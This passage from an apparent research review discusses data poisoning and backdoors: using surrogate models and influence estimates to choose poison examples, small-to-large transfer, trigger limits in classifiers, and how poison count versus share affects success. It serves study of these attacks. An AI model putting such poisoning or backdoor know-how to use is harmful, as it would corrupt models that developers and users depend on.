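In another test, Muhamed and colleagues used TRAK, a method that estimates from a model's gradients how much each example would contribute to the attack. They applied it to ten models and tried every resulting set on every model. For each model, the strongest set came from another model's estimates. They concluded that the estimates are specific to each model, but if so, a model's own estimates should have worked better than those from other models. The estimates may just have been poor. On Llama-3-8B, their correlations with the measured effects of single examples were 0.52, 0.23 and −0.17 for the three behaviours.

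### Small models as stand-ins for large ones

Developers also use surrogates, often testing training data on a small model before training a large one. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of several sizes on ten different datasets and compared their losses on six tests. Models with 57 million parameters were mostly good predictors of how the choice of dataset would affect models with 760 million, although training them took 1/175 of the computation. On some tests the small models were useful predictors even when they answered no better than chance. The smallest models, with 40 million parameters, were poor predictors on two question-answering tests.

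Replacing a whole dataset is a much larger change than adding a little poison. Khaddaj and colleagues studied something closer to the poisoner's problem by estimating how individual training examples affect image classifiers. On ImageNet, even estimates made with the large network itself poorly predicted its losses after training on different subsets of the data, with a correlation of only 0.21. Estimates from networks up to 1,000 times smaller did nearly as well, reaching 0.19.

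*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) describes a similar test on language models. The test used the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 to rank training examples by influence, then altered the top or bottom examples when training three other models. This ranking sometimes had a weaker effect than the trained model's own ranking and sometimes a stronger one.

### What carries over to classifiers

An unoptimised baseline is just as necessary for classifiers. The finding that the best surrogate is not always the one most like the target also applies to them, and it appeared in the experiments on handwritten digits and clustering too.

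Fixed triggers also work in classifiers, but the attacker usually has less freedom. Someone who poisons pretraining text writes both the trigger and the response, but an attacker who poisons a classifier's training data may not control the labels. Unlike a language model, which processes whatever text it receives, a classifier receives only the features chosen for it. If a malware detector does not record the property used as the trigger, the backdoor cannot work. An attacker without a surrogate may therefore still need to know the features.

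The finding that poisoning takes a near-constant number of documents has much less support outside language models. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested the effect of dataset size by increasing the number of poison images a hundredfold while keeping their share at 1%. The clean-label backdoor became far more successful, as expected if the number of poisoned examples matters most, but the convex polytope attack became much less successful. The test did not vary the number and the share separately.
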